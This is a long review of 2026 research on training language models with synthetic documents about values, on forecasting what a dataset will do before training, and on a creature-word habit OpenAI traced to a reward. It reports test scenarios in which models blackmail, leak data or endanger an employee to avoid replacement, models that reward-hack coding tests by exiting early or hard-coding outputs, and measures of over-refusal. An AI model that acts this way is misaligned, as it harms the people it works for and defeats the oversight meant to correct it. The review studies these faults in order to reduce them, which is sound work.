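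Of the twelve results from six models and two values, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed a joint effect for American values (16 points) but not for affordability (−4 points). Baines and colleagues trained each model once and lacked some of the original data and scoring code, which may explain some of the inconsistency. Even so, the documents do not reliably determine what a model of this size learns from ambiguous conversations.

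### An agent that faces replacement

Li and colleagues also tested the method on agentic misalignment, in scenarios similar to the blackmail test. An email agent learns that its company may replace it, and can leak confidential data or endanger an employee to prevent this. Their spec for this experiment addressed the same weakness by explaining how fear of termination can distort judgement and why an AI with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist thought about impermanence. The fine-tuning data consisted of single exchanges with a user, without tools, in which the assistant followed the spec.

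The main baseline used the same kind of conversations, with written reasoning before each response and without the documents. This is the first stage of *deliberative alignment*, which trains a model to reason about its rules before it answers. Baines and colleagues later reran the test on the models Li and colleagues had released. The table gives both sets of misalignment rates.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, original | Qwen2.5-32B, rerun | Qwen3-32B, original | Qwen3-32B, rerun |
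|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment training | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Conversations with reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations with reasoning | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The rerun confirms a very large benefit for Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, it reduces the advantage over the baseline from 7 points to about 3.

The documents also reduced the number of conversations needed. After training on 41 million tokens of documents, Qwen2.5 reached the same misalignment rate with about a fortieth of the conversations. Qwen3 needed a sixtieth as many if the conversations contained no reasoning and a tenth as many if they did. These savings don't count the tokens in the documents. If a conversation averages 500 tokens, the largest set that Li and colleagues tried (80,000 conversations) comes to 40 million tokens, about as many as the documents contain. The documents therefore save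 most when good conversations are expensive to produce, or when a developer can reuse the documents for several later datasets.

The advantage disappeared in one case. With enough reasoning conversations, Qwen3 came close to zero misalignment with or without the documents, so the test could not show a further benefit. Li and colleagues accept that their method may add little to reasoning training on a very large scale. These experiments used one training run per setting.

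### Explained values and extra rules

A developer can expand a spec by explaining its rules or by adding rules. Li and colleagues compared these approaches using three specs built on the same five rules. The first only stated the rules. The second also explained the values behind each rule, and the third, which was as long as the second, divided the rules into many subrules. The amount of training data was the same for all three.

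Explanations and subrules both reduced misalignment. They differed more in how often a model reinterpreted its own rules to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

Each subrule settles one more kind of case, while an explanation may help with cases that nobody listed. That would be a considerable advantage in a test so unlike the fine-tuning conversations. However, the subrules also worked, and every version kept the five rules, so the result does not show that a developer should replace rules with values.

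### Constitution documents and stories

Li and colleagues' spec was about the fault they tested, so their documents were less general than they seem. Anthropic's documents on Claude's constitution were broader, and the constitution does not directly mention the honeypot scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on these documents and then on a small set of general conversations.

Some documents discussed Claude directly, while others were openly fictional stories about AIs that acted in line with the constitution. A pre-trained model wrote the first set of stories, which totalled 14 million tokens and did not target blackmail or similar temptations. A later set of about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) narrated the thoughts of characters who set healthy boundaries, managed self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Adding this set to the earlier documents reduced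 blackmail and other honeypot misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether the psychological content was necessary, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

Training on a large mixture of documents and stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, a large but incomplete improvement from data very unlike the test. Training on advice to users left misbehaviour at about 1% across the three honeypots, but that experiment started with a model that had already had safety training.

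Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the document format mattered. They had Claude turn each document into a conversation in which a user asks a question and the assistant answers with roughly the same text. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution more accurately and made up less, but the difference was small on open-ended questions. The researchers think documents worked better because models have already learned to absorb facts from them, whereas a conversation full of unfamiliar claims may also teach a model that the assistant invents things.

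Conversations may still be the better way to teach behaviour. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026) applied a method based on model spec midtraining to Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They report that fine-tuning on conversations instilled the traits robustly, including in situations unlike the training data.

Kutasov and colleagues found that the models with better factual recall also did better on open-ended questions and blackmailed less, which is evidence against the concern that a model could memorise the constitution without acting on it. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, so a model can evidently learn a description of Claude without fully applying it to itself. The gap between these answers remained after further training on high-quality conversations, and Claude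 Opus 4.5 has it too.

To see whether the benefit lasts, Kutasov and colleagues put four versions of a Haiku-sized model through RL. One had trained only on general conversations, and the other three had first trained on constitution documents. These three began with better alignment scores and kept their lead. However, all the RL environments rewarded harmlessness, so they pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. The researchers do not claim that documents would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

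### Effects that faded after reasoning training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports an experiment with the dataset from *Alignment Pretraining*, so the model in training had not written any of the documents. One copy of a model about the size of o4-mini trained on 230,000 documents (340 million tokens) in which AIs chose the aligned action. A second copy trained on the same amount of text about AIs that misbehaved, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through a less favourable kind of later training, which consisted of SFT and RL on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

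On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copy with the good examples did best and the copy with the bad examples did worst. The two were about equally aligned on five of seven conversation tests. On the other two, the good examples led to less blackmail, but the bad examples led to better scores on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. Both copies did at least as well on all seven tests as the copy without documents. On agent tasks, which included impossible coding problems and tests for covert rule-breaking, the three copies did not differ significantly on average.

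If stories about bad AIs help as much as stories about good ones, imitation is unlikely to explain the benefit. OpenAI suggests that both sets may make the topic of alignment more prominent in the model, so that it learns good behaviour faster during RL. This would also fit Lowet and Kurzeja's finding that control documents containing no values made a model easier to jailbreak.

### Two motives for the same choice

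Baines and colleagues looked more closely at what later training does to the effect. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. The dispatcher can pick the cheapest crew or follow a charter that shares out the work by skill, past assignments and similar criteria, and never mentions price. Several models, mostly from OpenAI and Google, wrote documents about dispatchers with one motive or the other, and the models being trained wrote none of them.

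A program then produced 8,192 fine-tuning examples in which the cheapest crew was also the charter's choice. Like the cheese conversations, these fit both motives. The test used voyages on which the motives led to different crews. The table shows how often models chose the charter's crew. Figures in brackets are for a control model trained on unrelated text. The last column shows the results when 2% of the fine-tuning examples favoured a cheaper crew over the charter's choice.

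| Model | Tokens of charter documents | Ambiguous examples only | With 2% profit examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 50 million | 65% (22%) | 9% (8%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 190 million | 75% (43%) | 5% (10%) |
| GLM-4.5-Air (110B) | 190 million | 90% (37%) | 13% (5%) |

With ambiguous examples, the documents strongly affected all three models but had no effect on the smaller Gemma 3 4B. The profit examples then removed nearly all of this effect, although there were only 164 of them, an estimated 50,000 to 200,000 tokens in total based on the usual length of an example. Increasing the documents for GLM-4.5-Air to a billion tokens raised the final rate only from 13% to 17%.

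This result is less strange than it looks from the token counts. The 2% of examples that could separate the motives all favoured profit, and the other 98% fit both equally well, so a model that learns from its training data should move towards profit. The more troubling result came from a mixture in which 10% of the examples favoured the charter and 10% favoured profit. Because that evidence was balanced, the documents could still have decided the outcome, but most of their effect disappeared.

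In the opposite direction, the documents' effect persisted more than Baines and colleagues' summary, which describes a reversal, suggests. After 164 charter examples, the GLM model trained on the documents about profit still chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time and the charter's crew 38% of the time. The control model chose the charter's crew 77% of the time after the same examples.

Random variation is another limit. Baines and colleagues trained four control versions of Gemma 3 27B on different amounts of unrelated text, and their charter rates after ambiguous examples ranged from 26% to 43%. Most conditions had only one training run, so differences of about ten points are weak evidence.

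They also added conflicting examples to Li and colleagues' experiment on agentic misalignment. In this experiment, the remaining examples agreed with the documents instead of being neutral. When 2% of the conversations contradicted the spec, Qwen2.5's misalignment rose from 6% to 31% with the documents and from 44% to 65% without them. The documents kept misalignment lower but did not make the model less sensitive to bad examples, which added 25 percentage points with documents and 21 without. At 20% bad examples, the model with documents was as misaligned as one with no alignment training.

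### Rules that appear only in the documents

The best argument for training on documents is that they can cover situations missing from the demonstrations. To test this, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on demonstrations that always followed the charter but never depended on two of its seven rules, while the documents explained all seven.

Every model learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, with or without documents. On the other two rules, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's score from 19% to 53% and Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%. The documents therefore improved coverage, but both models remained far less reliable on these two rules than on the other five.

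About half of the documents worked through a specific case, and part of the gain came from these demonstrations. When Baines and colleagues replaced the cases with general descriptions, the gains on the two missing rules shrank in both models. In the earlier test with ambiguous examples, documents without worked cases raised Gemma 3 12B's charter rate from 22% to 37%, whereas documents with them raised it to 65%. A developer who cannot demonstrate a behaviour even in a document should therefore expect less from this method.

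Further fine-tuning can also undo some of what a model learned from the documents. Baines and colleagues wrote documents about "Python 4", an imaginary programming language, then fine-tuned models on code that used four of its unusual rules. In the largest model, use of those rules rose from 76% to 91%, while use of four other rules, which appeared only in the documents, fell from 75% to 50%. The narrow fine-tuning weakened knowledge that the broad document set had just added, even though about a tenth of the fine-tuning data was general replay data.

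The documents themselves caused some drift. After training on charter or profit documents, GLM-4.5-Air followed instructions slightly less well and refused somewhat more harmless requests, though its MMLU accuracy hardly changed.

The effect of the charter documents also depended on the training method. In Gemma-4-26B-A4B, they raised the charter rate after SFT on ambiguous examples by 34 points according to the main text, or 20 according to the full results table. After RL on the same task without written reasoning, the difference was 8 points. When the model reasoned first, it often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, but still chose the cheapest crew.

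### Documents that changed opinions

The GLM model trained on 2% profit examples could still explain the charter, and it endorsed following rules over profit about as often as the model trained without those examples. Asking about its values would therefore not have revealed the change in its choices. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a similar gap between stated values and choices in a higher-stakes case.

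The experiments involved reward hacking, which can lead to emergent misalignment when a model learns it during RL. One defence is *inoculation prompting*. During training, the developer adds an instruction that presents the bad behaviour as acceptable, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. For example, the instruction may say that passing the tests is the only goal and that exploiting them is fine. The usual explanation is that a model that cheats with permission has less reason to take on the character of a cheat.

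An instruction of this kind works only if the developer controls the later training, so Jose and Stastny asked whether documents could protect a model in advance. Claude models wrote about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and repair weaknesses in their tests. Jose and Stastny trained a different model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, on these and an equal amount of ordinary pre-training text, so the documents were teacher-generated. They then trained it with RL on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by stopping the program early or hard-coding the expected outputs.

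The documents had the intended effect on what the model said. It described reward hacking favourably, kept to this view in debates and under hostile prompts, and rated its own hacked solutions more highly. But after RL it was more misaligned than a model trained without the documents. Four runs with the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, while five runs without them scored 0.25 to 0.36. The scale averages ten measures, including blackmail to prevent monitoring and framing a colleague. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, so the probability of such a complete separation by chance is about 0.008. Models trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

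Some of the misalignment appeared before RL. The documents alone increased blackmail in the monitoring scenario, but the main result remained when Jose and Stastny left that scenario out. They suspect that the documents strengthened a link between reward hacking and bad behaviour that the model had already learned in pre-training.

A second set of documents did steer later training. About 19,000 documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After RL, the model justified its ethical choices by their consequences much more often, whereas RL without the documents had no such effect. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than break an old one. The cheese experiment fits this idea, because pre-training is unlikely to have linked cream cheese to a political view. But the conclusion comes from one model, one RL environment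 and two sets of documents that also differed in size and subject.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, partly succeeded in teaching a model a new association. They added a token to the model's vocabulary and trained the model on documents in which the token named a mode, and AIs could misbehave only in that mode. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token.

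In a 120-billion-parameter model, harmful advice fell from 49% to 21%, and misalignment on other tests fell from 41% to 17%. Inoculation prompting reduced harmful advice further and did about as well on the other tests, without any documents. The learned boundary was also weak, since just mentioning a "quarantine mode" in ordinary words in the test prompt raised harmful advice from 21% to 51% and misalignment on the other tests from 17% to 37%.

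More documents did not strengthen the protection. In a separate series of runs, misalignment outside the advice task was lowest (19%) with 300 million tokens of documents and rose to 26% with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that with enough documents, the model may learn the examples of misbehaviour better than the condition that limits them.

### Why the results differ

| Work | Model | Document tokens | Later training | Effect of the documents |
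|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen, 32B | 41 million | Conversations that follow the same spec | Large reduction in misalignment |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude, Sonnet and Haiku sizes | 14 million and more | General conversations, then RL for harmlessness | Large reduction, which lasted |
| OpenAI | o4-mini size | 340 million | Reasoning training without safety data | Little effect far from the documents |
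| Baines and colleagues | 4B to 110B | 1 million to 1 billion | Neutral or conflicting examples | Strong, then nearly gone |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama, 70B | 200 million | RL that rewards cheating | More misalignment |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Nemotron, 30B to 550B | 10 million to 1.8 billion | Harmful advice under a special token | Partial reduction at 120B |

The number of tokens does not explain the pattern. Li and colleagues got a large effect from 41 million tokens, while OpenAI got very little from eight times as many. Model size explains only part of it. Very small models may not respond at all, as with Gemma 3 4B, but O'Brien and colleagues' method worked better at 120 billion parameters than at 30 or 550 billion. They had tuned the method's settings for the 120B model, so the other two may have needed different ones.

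The results divide more clearly by the training that came after the documents. The two most positive studies followed the documents with conversations or RL that rewarded similar behaviour. OpenAI's reasoning training gave the model no examples of safe conduct, and Jose and Stastny's RL rewarded the opposite. According to Baines and colleagues, Cho and colleagues also found weaker effects from constitution documents when a model had to resist active pressure or when later SFT conflicted with the documents. Jose and Stastny describe an exception, in which Khursheed and colleagues added documents to conversations based on a constitution and found no further improvement in alignment, though they were trying to repair a model trained only to be helpful.

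The amount of training between the documents and the test could also matter. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) notes that a model may be influenced more by documents it was trained on recently. Li and colleagues tested their models after a fairly short round of fine-tuning, while OpenAI ran long reasoning training between the documents and the test. *Alignment Pretraining* argues that early habits are hard to overwrite, because models tend to return to what they learned in pre-training. But then they would also tend to return to what they learned from the trillions of tokens that came before the documents, including any link between cheating and bad character.

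The studies also used different kinds of documents and tests. Li and colleagues used documents explaining why an AI should accept its own replacement, then tested the AI by threatening to replace it. OpenAI's documents described choices in fictional scenarios, and their effect was clearest on questions about similar scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues' constitution documents are the best evidence that the effect can extend to situations less like those in the documents, but only Anthropic has tested them.

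Baines and colleagues changed only the fine-tuning examples, and O'Brien and colleagues changed only the number of documents. But no experiment in the table trained a model on Li and colleagues' documents and then applied OpenAI's reasoning training. Doing so, once with safety conversations and once without, would show whether the documents or the later training caused the difference between those two results. Until then, a developer who uses documents should test the model's actions after all other training is complete, because its opinions straight after midtraining are a poor guide to how it will act.

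## Studies that forecast a dataset's effects before training

Three recent studies try to predict part of a dataset's effect before a model trains on it. One forecasts new faults, one forecasts which values will change together, and one picks the synthetic examples most likely to help with a task. All three beat simple baselines, but none forecast the results of both a narrow fix and a broad expansion for the same fault.

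### Forecasting new faults

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a separate study from the earlier one on ten faults. The team fine-tuned 17 models on selections from 32 datasets and tested them for 16 faults, including sycophancy, deception and excessive refusal. This gave over 5,000 questions about whether training a particular model on a particular dataset would make a particular fault more common.

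Each of the 32 datasets had 1,000 examples. Ten datasets each taught one fault in one subject, such as flattery in business advice. GPT-4o wrote the responses, and the researchers kept those that contained the fault but that a GPT-5 monitor predicted a safety reviewer would miss. Another six were harmless question-and-answer sets written by GPT-5.4. Neither generator was among the 17 models, so none of these sets was self-synthesised. The other 16 datasets came from two public post-training collections, Dolci and UltraChat. Faulty examples replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the data in ten of them, and the remaining six were clean controls.

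The researchers measured each fault with 200 multiple-choice questions that had one misaligned option each. They counted a fault as having emerged if the model chose that option significantly more often after training, and if the increase also exceeded

μ + Kσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the same model's change after training on the six harmless sets, and K is a multiplier set for each model. If harmless training raised a model's sycophancy by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 and K = 2, only an increase of more than 2 points would count. This separates the effect of the data's content from the drift that any fine-tuning causes.

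The forecast combines four numbers:

- α, how often the fault emerged in earlier training runs.
- γ, how coherently the dataset encourages this fault. GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 examples and writes a short report, and Gemini 2.5 Pro uses it to give a score from 0 to 100, averaged over five readings.
- B, the highest such score for any of the 16 faults.
- b, how often the model shows the fault before training.

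With each number expressed in standard deviations from its average, the fitted probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

If all four variables are average, p is 12%. It rises to 48% for a dataset one standard deviation above average on both B and γ, and to 71% if the fault is also one standard deviation more common than average. B and γ are almost perfectly correlated (0.97), and dropping γ leaves the accuracy unchanged, so the negative weight on γ does not mean that encouraging a fault makes it rarer.

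B is the closest thing here to a measure of spread. It had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of faults that emerged, as one would expect if emergent misalignment depends on the character the data implies.

### What the accuracy depends on

The test used the five most capable models and nine datasets, none of which had been used to fit the formula. The fault emerged in 95 of 426 cases. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a random case where the fault emerged received a higher forecast than a random case where it did not. Random forecasts would score 0.5 on average.

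| Forecast | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The target model, asked about itself | 0.448 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best of 17 models asked directly | 0.653 |
| An open model fine-tuned on earlier results | 0.682 |
| The fault's base rate (α alone) | 0.713 |
| Frontier models shown how weaker models changed after training on the same data | 0.72–0.76 |
| All four numbers | 0.801 |

The base rate, which ignores the dataset, beat every model that was asked directly. But it gives every dataset the same forecast for a given fault, so it cannot help a developer choose between two datasets. On that narrower task, its AUROC was exactly 0.5, compared with 0.79 for the full formula.

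The formula is much less useful for predicting where drift will appear. For a given dataset, it ranked the faults no better than a version that used only α and b (0.841 for both). Inspecting the data therefore helped identify a hazardous dataset, but didn't help predict which faults it would cause.

The formula would also produce many false alarms. It was right 69.7% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of both outcomes, but the outcome it warns about actually occurred in 95 of 426 cases. At that rate, only about 40% of its warnings would be correct, assuming it erred equally often on each outcome.

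Six of the nine test datasets were versions of UltraChat, so the main result depends on few independent sources. When Chen and colleagues randomly split the models and datasets 200 times, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

Most of the work is in fitting the formula, which required 154 fine-tuning runs, one for each combination of model and dataset. Forecasting the effects of a new dataset then takes one report and 80 scores (five for each of 16 faults). The target model must also answer the test questions once, but it needs no training. Accuracy levelled off at about 1,000 of the 2,336 training cases, so fewer cases might be enough.

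### Removing the examples behind a warning

Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to filter data. A classifier guided by the forecasts removed 244 of 1,000 clean UltraChat examples. Four models trained on the remaining 756 showed less misalignment on the multiple-choice questions than models trained on all 1,000, but only by 0.04 to 1.1 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, removing 244 examples at random worked better. In 1,500 Petri audits of GPT-4.1, filtering made no clear difference.

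Filtering helped more when the data contained more sycophantic advice. When such advice made up 10% of the data, filtering reduced the added misalignment by 26% in one model and 59% in another.

The labels record only whether a fault gets worse, so a correction set that eliminated sycophancy would receive the same label as one that did nothing. The method can therefore predict drift, including over-refusal, but not whether a fix will work.

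### Which values change together

A developer planning a broad expansion also needs to know what else will change when a model learns a value. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained four open base models (7 to 32 billion parameters) on one value at a time. For DPO, they selected 4,000 pairs per value from public preference datasets, which had enough material for 49 of the 66 values. For SFT, they used 5,000 synthetic prompts per value, with model-written responses steered towards that value.

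They then tested each model in scenarios where two values conflict. If a is how strongly the model favours a second value before training, and a′ is the same measure afterwards, the carry-over is

(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ ≥ a, and (a′ − a) / a otherwise.

If training on honesty raises a model's support for fairness from 0.40 to 0.55, the carry-over is 0.15/0.60 = 0.25, a quarter of the possible gain. If support instead falls to 0.30, the carry-over is −0.10/0.40 = −0.25.

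To predict this carry-over between values, the researchers had the base model write responses for and against each value, and recorded the average difference in its internal activity. They expected two values with similar differences to change together. The best methods of this kind had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured carry-over. A simple baseline that compared the wording of the values' descriptions reached only 0.05, which suggests that principles with similar wording in a constitution aren't necessarily learned together.

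A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings. A developer can use the similarity score to decide which side effects to test first, but many of its predictions for individual pairs will be wrong. The score is the same in both directions, although honesty may affect fairness more than the reverse. This is a fairly small limitation, since the best possible symmetrical score would still reach a correlation of 0.89.

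The method takes little compute compared with measuring carry-over directly, which took 460 training runs (49 with DPO and 66 with SFT on each of four models). The similarity scores also agreed closely between models, with an average correlation of 0.84, so scores computed on a small model might be useful for a larger one.

The method sorted 266 values seen in Claude's conversations into four groups: care for the user's relationships and emotional growth, rigour in reasoning and work, concern for society and third parties, and professional and intellectual integrity. These groups matched the measured carry-over better than two existing classifications did. Some carry-over is unwelcome, as in an experiment Liu and colleagues cite, where training models to be warmer also made them more sycophantic and less accurate.

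The similarity between values may also affect how firmly a model holds them. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 random sets of six values, then inserted into the conversation a response that violated those values and checked whether the model returned to the values afterwards. Models trained on more similar values returned more often (correlation 0.43). A broad dataset could therefore cover many values but instil each less firmly, though the evidence comes from one small model and sets that no developer would have chosen.

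### Right prompts with wrong answers

Covering the right situations is not enough if the responses are wrong. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection*, show why with a linear model trained on real and synthetic examples together. Let μ be the amount of synthetic information about one feature of the inputs, relative to the real information. Under their simplifying assumptions, the synthetic data reduces the error from that feature in proportion to

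σ² μ/(1 + μ) − τ² μ/(1 + μ)² − η² (μ/(1 + μ))²

The first term is the benefit of more information, where σ² is the random noise in the real labels. The second is the harm from any extra random noise in the synthetic labels, τ², and the third is the harm from their systematic error, η².

When σ² = 1, τ² = 0 and η² = 2, adding a third as much synthetic information as real information cuts the error by 12.5%. Adding an equal amount leaves the error unchanged, and adding three times as much raises it by 37.5%. Without the systematic error, the same three amounts would cut it by 25%, 50% and 75%. Self-synthesised data is especially prone to this problem because its errors are often systematic.

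Ba and colleagues also prove that without trusted examples, a developer cannot tell from the synthetic labels alone whether they are right or consistently wrong. This is a serious difficulty for broad expansion, which is most attractive when trusted examples are missing. In those cases, the developer needs at least a few checked responses.

Their selection method therefore gives each candidate two scores. The first, h, estimates how much one training step on the candidate would reduce the loss on a small set of trusted examples, called the probe set. It uses the product of gradients that describes interference between tasks, with a penalty for large steps. The second, a, measures how much the prompt adds to what the data already covers:

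a = φᵀA⁻¹QA⁻¹φ / (1 + φᵀA⁻¹φ)

Here φ is a list of numbers that represents the prompt, A summarises the prompts in the real data and the examples selected so far, and Q summarises the prompts in the probe set. At step s, the method takes the 2s candidates with the highest h and, from those not already selected, adds the one with the highest a.

### A selection by hand

Suppose a developer wants to reduce sycophancy and has five candidates. Each prompt contains either a bare objection or sound evidence, and the probe set is half of each. The existing data has a coverage of 4 for bare objections and 1 for evidence. If each kind of prompt is a separate feature of length 1, the coverage score simplifies to

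a = 0.5 / (c(c + 1))

where c is the current coverage of that kind.

| Candidate | User offers | Response | h | a at step 1 | a at step 2 | a at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bare objection | Keeps a right answer | 0.9 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 2 | Sound evidence | Corrects a wrong answer | 0.8 | **0.250** | – | – |
| 3 | Bare objection | Keeps a right answer | 0.7 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
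| 4 | Sound evidence | Corrects a wrong answer | 0.6 | 0.250 | **0.083** | – |
| 5 | Sound evidence | Repeats a wrong answer | −0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | **0.042** |

At step 1, the shortlist contains candidates 1 and 2, and the method selects candidate 2, which raises the coverage of evidence to 2. At step 2, the shortlist contains candidates 1, 3 and 4, and the method selects candidate 4. Coverage alone could not have distinguished these two from candidate 5, because it ignores the response.

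In a third step, the shortlist would include every remaining candidate, and the method would select candidate 5, although its negative h predicts harm. The rule uses the order of the h scores but ignores their sign, so it is safe only if the pool contains many more good candidates than the developer needs. A developer could prevent this error by discarding every candidate with a negative h.

Ba and colleagues selected training examples for a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 4,096 teacher-generated solutions to mathematical problems, 65% of them verified as correct. After training on 128 examples chosen by their method, the model solved 87.34% of 1,024 held-out school problems, compared with 86.07% for the best rival method and 85.19% for selection by coverage alone. The lead over the best rival is about 13 problems, and it disappeared at 512 examples. The method requires a gradient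 for every candidate, 512 trusted examples for the probe set and a model already trained on real data, which is practical at this size. It has not been shown to work on alignment data, where a trusted answer is harder to define than in arithmetic.

### Asking the model after training

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, had fine-tuned models describe their own unintended changes, a method that detects drift after training but does not forecast it. They collected 213 public fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B and measured how each differed from its original model in 13 categories of harmful request. They then trained an *introspection adapter*, a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe how it has changed.

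The table shows how often the answer was right when the choices were safer, unchanged and riskier. Random guessing would score 33.3%.

| Method | Qwen, new models | Gemma, new models | Qwen, new models and categories | Gemma, new models and categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model asked directly | 12.9% | 29.4% | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Most common training label | 64.6% | 53.7% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Classifier on internal activity | 66.4% | 50.9% | 45.0% | 47.1% |
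| Introspection adapter | 72.6% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 51.9% |

Without the adapter, the models were worse than random guessing. With it, they beat the simple baseline by about 7 or 8 points in three of the four comparisons and by 1 in the other. The classifier did better when the models were familiar and only the categories were new, so Yoshida and colleagues do not claim that the adapter is clearly more accurate. Unlike the classifier, though, the adapter can describe a change in words.

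Producing a new report takes little compute, but the training labels required about 324,000 judged responses (1,523 prompts for each of 213 models). The labels also measure only compliance with harmful requests, so over-refusal could appear as an improvement in the adapter's reports.

### What a developer can decide today

The fault forecasts are good enough to decide which datasets to inspect first, but too unreliable to approve a dataset without a test. They also require someone to name the faults in advance. A search like A3's, which looks for related queries that trigger a fault, could help name them. The value maps can suggest side effects to test, and the selection method can help choose among candidates when trusted answers exist.

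Developers cannot yet use any of these tools to choose between a narrow fix and a broad expansion. The fault forecasts come from SFT on 1,000 examples, whereas production training combines much larger datasets with RL. Their test models included GPT-4.1 and an open model with 120 billion parameters, but the largest models had 32 billion parameters in the value experiments and 1.5 billion in the selection experiment. None of the studies tested its predictions on a developer's full production training. The multiple-choice questions are another weakness because improvements on them did not clearly carry over to the Petri conversations.

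For a developer without many past training runs, a small pilot may be more useful than a forecasting system. When Chen and colleagues showed frontier models the results of training weaker models on the same dataset, AUROC rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76, and the first weaker model provided most of the gain. A single run on a small model can also measure whether the original fault has become less common, which the fault forecasts do not cover.

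## What deployed models have shown

Unlike the forecasting studies, developers' reports on released models cover full production training runs, which combine many datasets and rewards. These reports rarely include controls, so readers need to distinguish what a developer measured from the cause it inferred.

### Creature words in OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit that the company first saw clearly in GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. The model kept putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors. Users had complained that it was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher asked for "goblin" and "gremlin" to be included in a check for verbal tics. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

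The words became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found most of them in one optional setting. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language and warned against self-seriousness. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Per response, that is

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as many mentions as in all other responses.

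A playful prompt could explain some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare RL training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs on the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. If the reward were unrelated to these words, this would be expected in about half of the datasets. OpenAI does not report how many datasets it audited or how large the score differences were.

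The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as the words became more common with the prompt, they also became more common without it, by nearly the same proportion. For example, a tripling could mean a rise from 1% to 3% of responses with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.03% without it.

If training had made the words more likely everywhere, we would expect both rates to rise by the same proportion. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. Adding c to the logit of a rare token multiplies its probability by about eᶜ, whatever the prompt, so c = 1.1 would triple both rates. OpenAI did not measure the logits, so this is only one possible mechanism.

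OpenAI inferred from the parallel increase that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training. The inference is reasonable, but another part of the training could have raised both rates. Repeating the run without the Nerdy reward would settle the question, but OpenAI does not report having done so.

### The proposed feedback loop

OpenAI suggests that reusing the model's outputs then spread the habit further:

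1. RL rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded outputs contain a creature word.
3. The word becomes more common in the model's attempts during training.
4. Some of those attempts become SFT data.
5. A model trained on that data uses the word even more readily.

The attempts in step 4 are self-synthesised data if they are used to train the same model or its successor. Model collapse would normally make a rare word rarer, but here the reward selected for it. Under Africa and Mani's condition, such selection makes a tic more common.

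The reward audit supports the first two steps, and the rising rate during training supports the third. For the fourth, OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found other tic words, including "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon". Most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

Step 5 has the weakest support. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality and still used the words more than GPT-5.4, as we would expect if the loop were real. But OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so the faulty reward may have affected that model directly. OpenAI doesn't say how many creature examples there were, and it doesn't isolate how much of the increase came from reused outputs. Isolating that share would take four training runs, one for each combination of using or removing the reward and keeping or removing the creature examples.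 The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* presents the loop as an established cause, which goes beyond this evidence.

### Removing the cause or suppressing the habit

OpenAI's remedies acted at different points:

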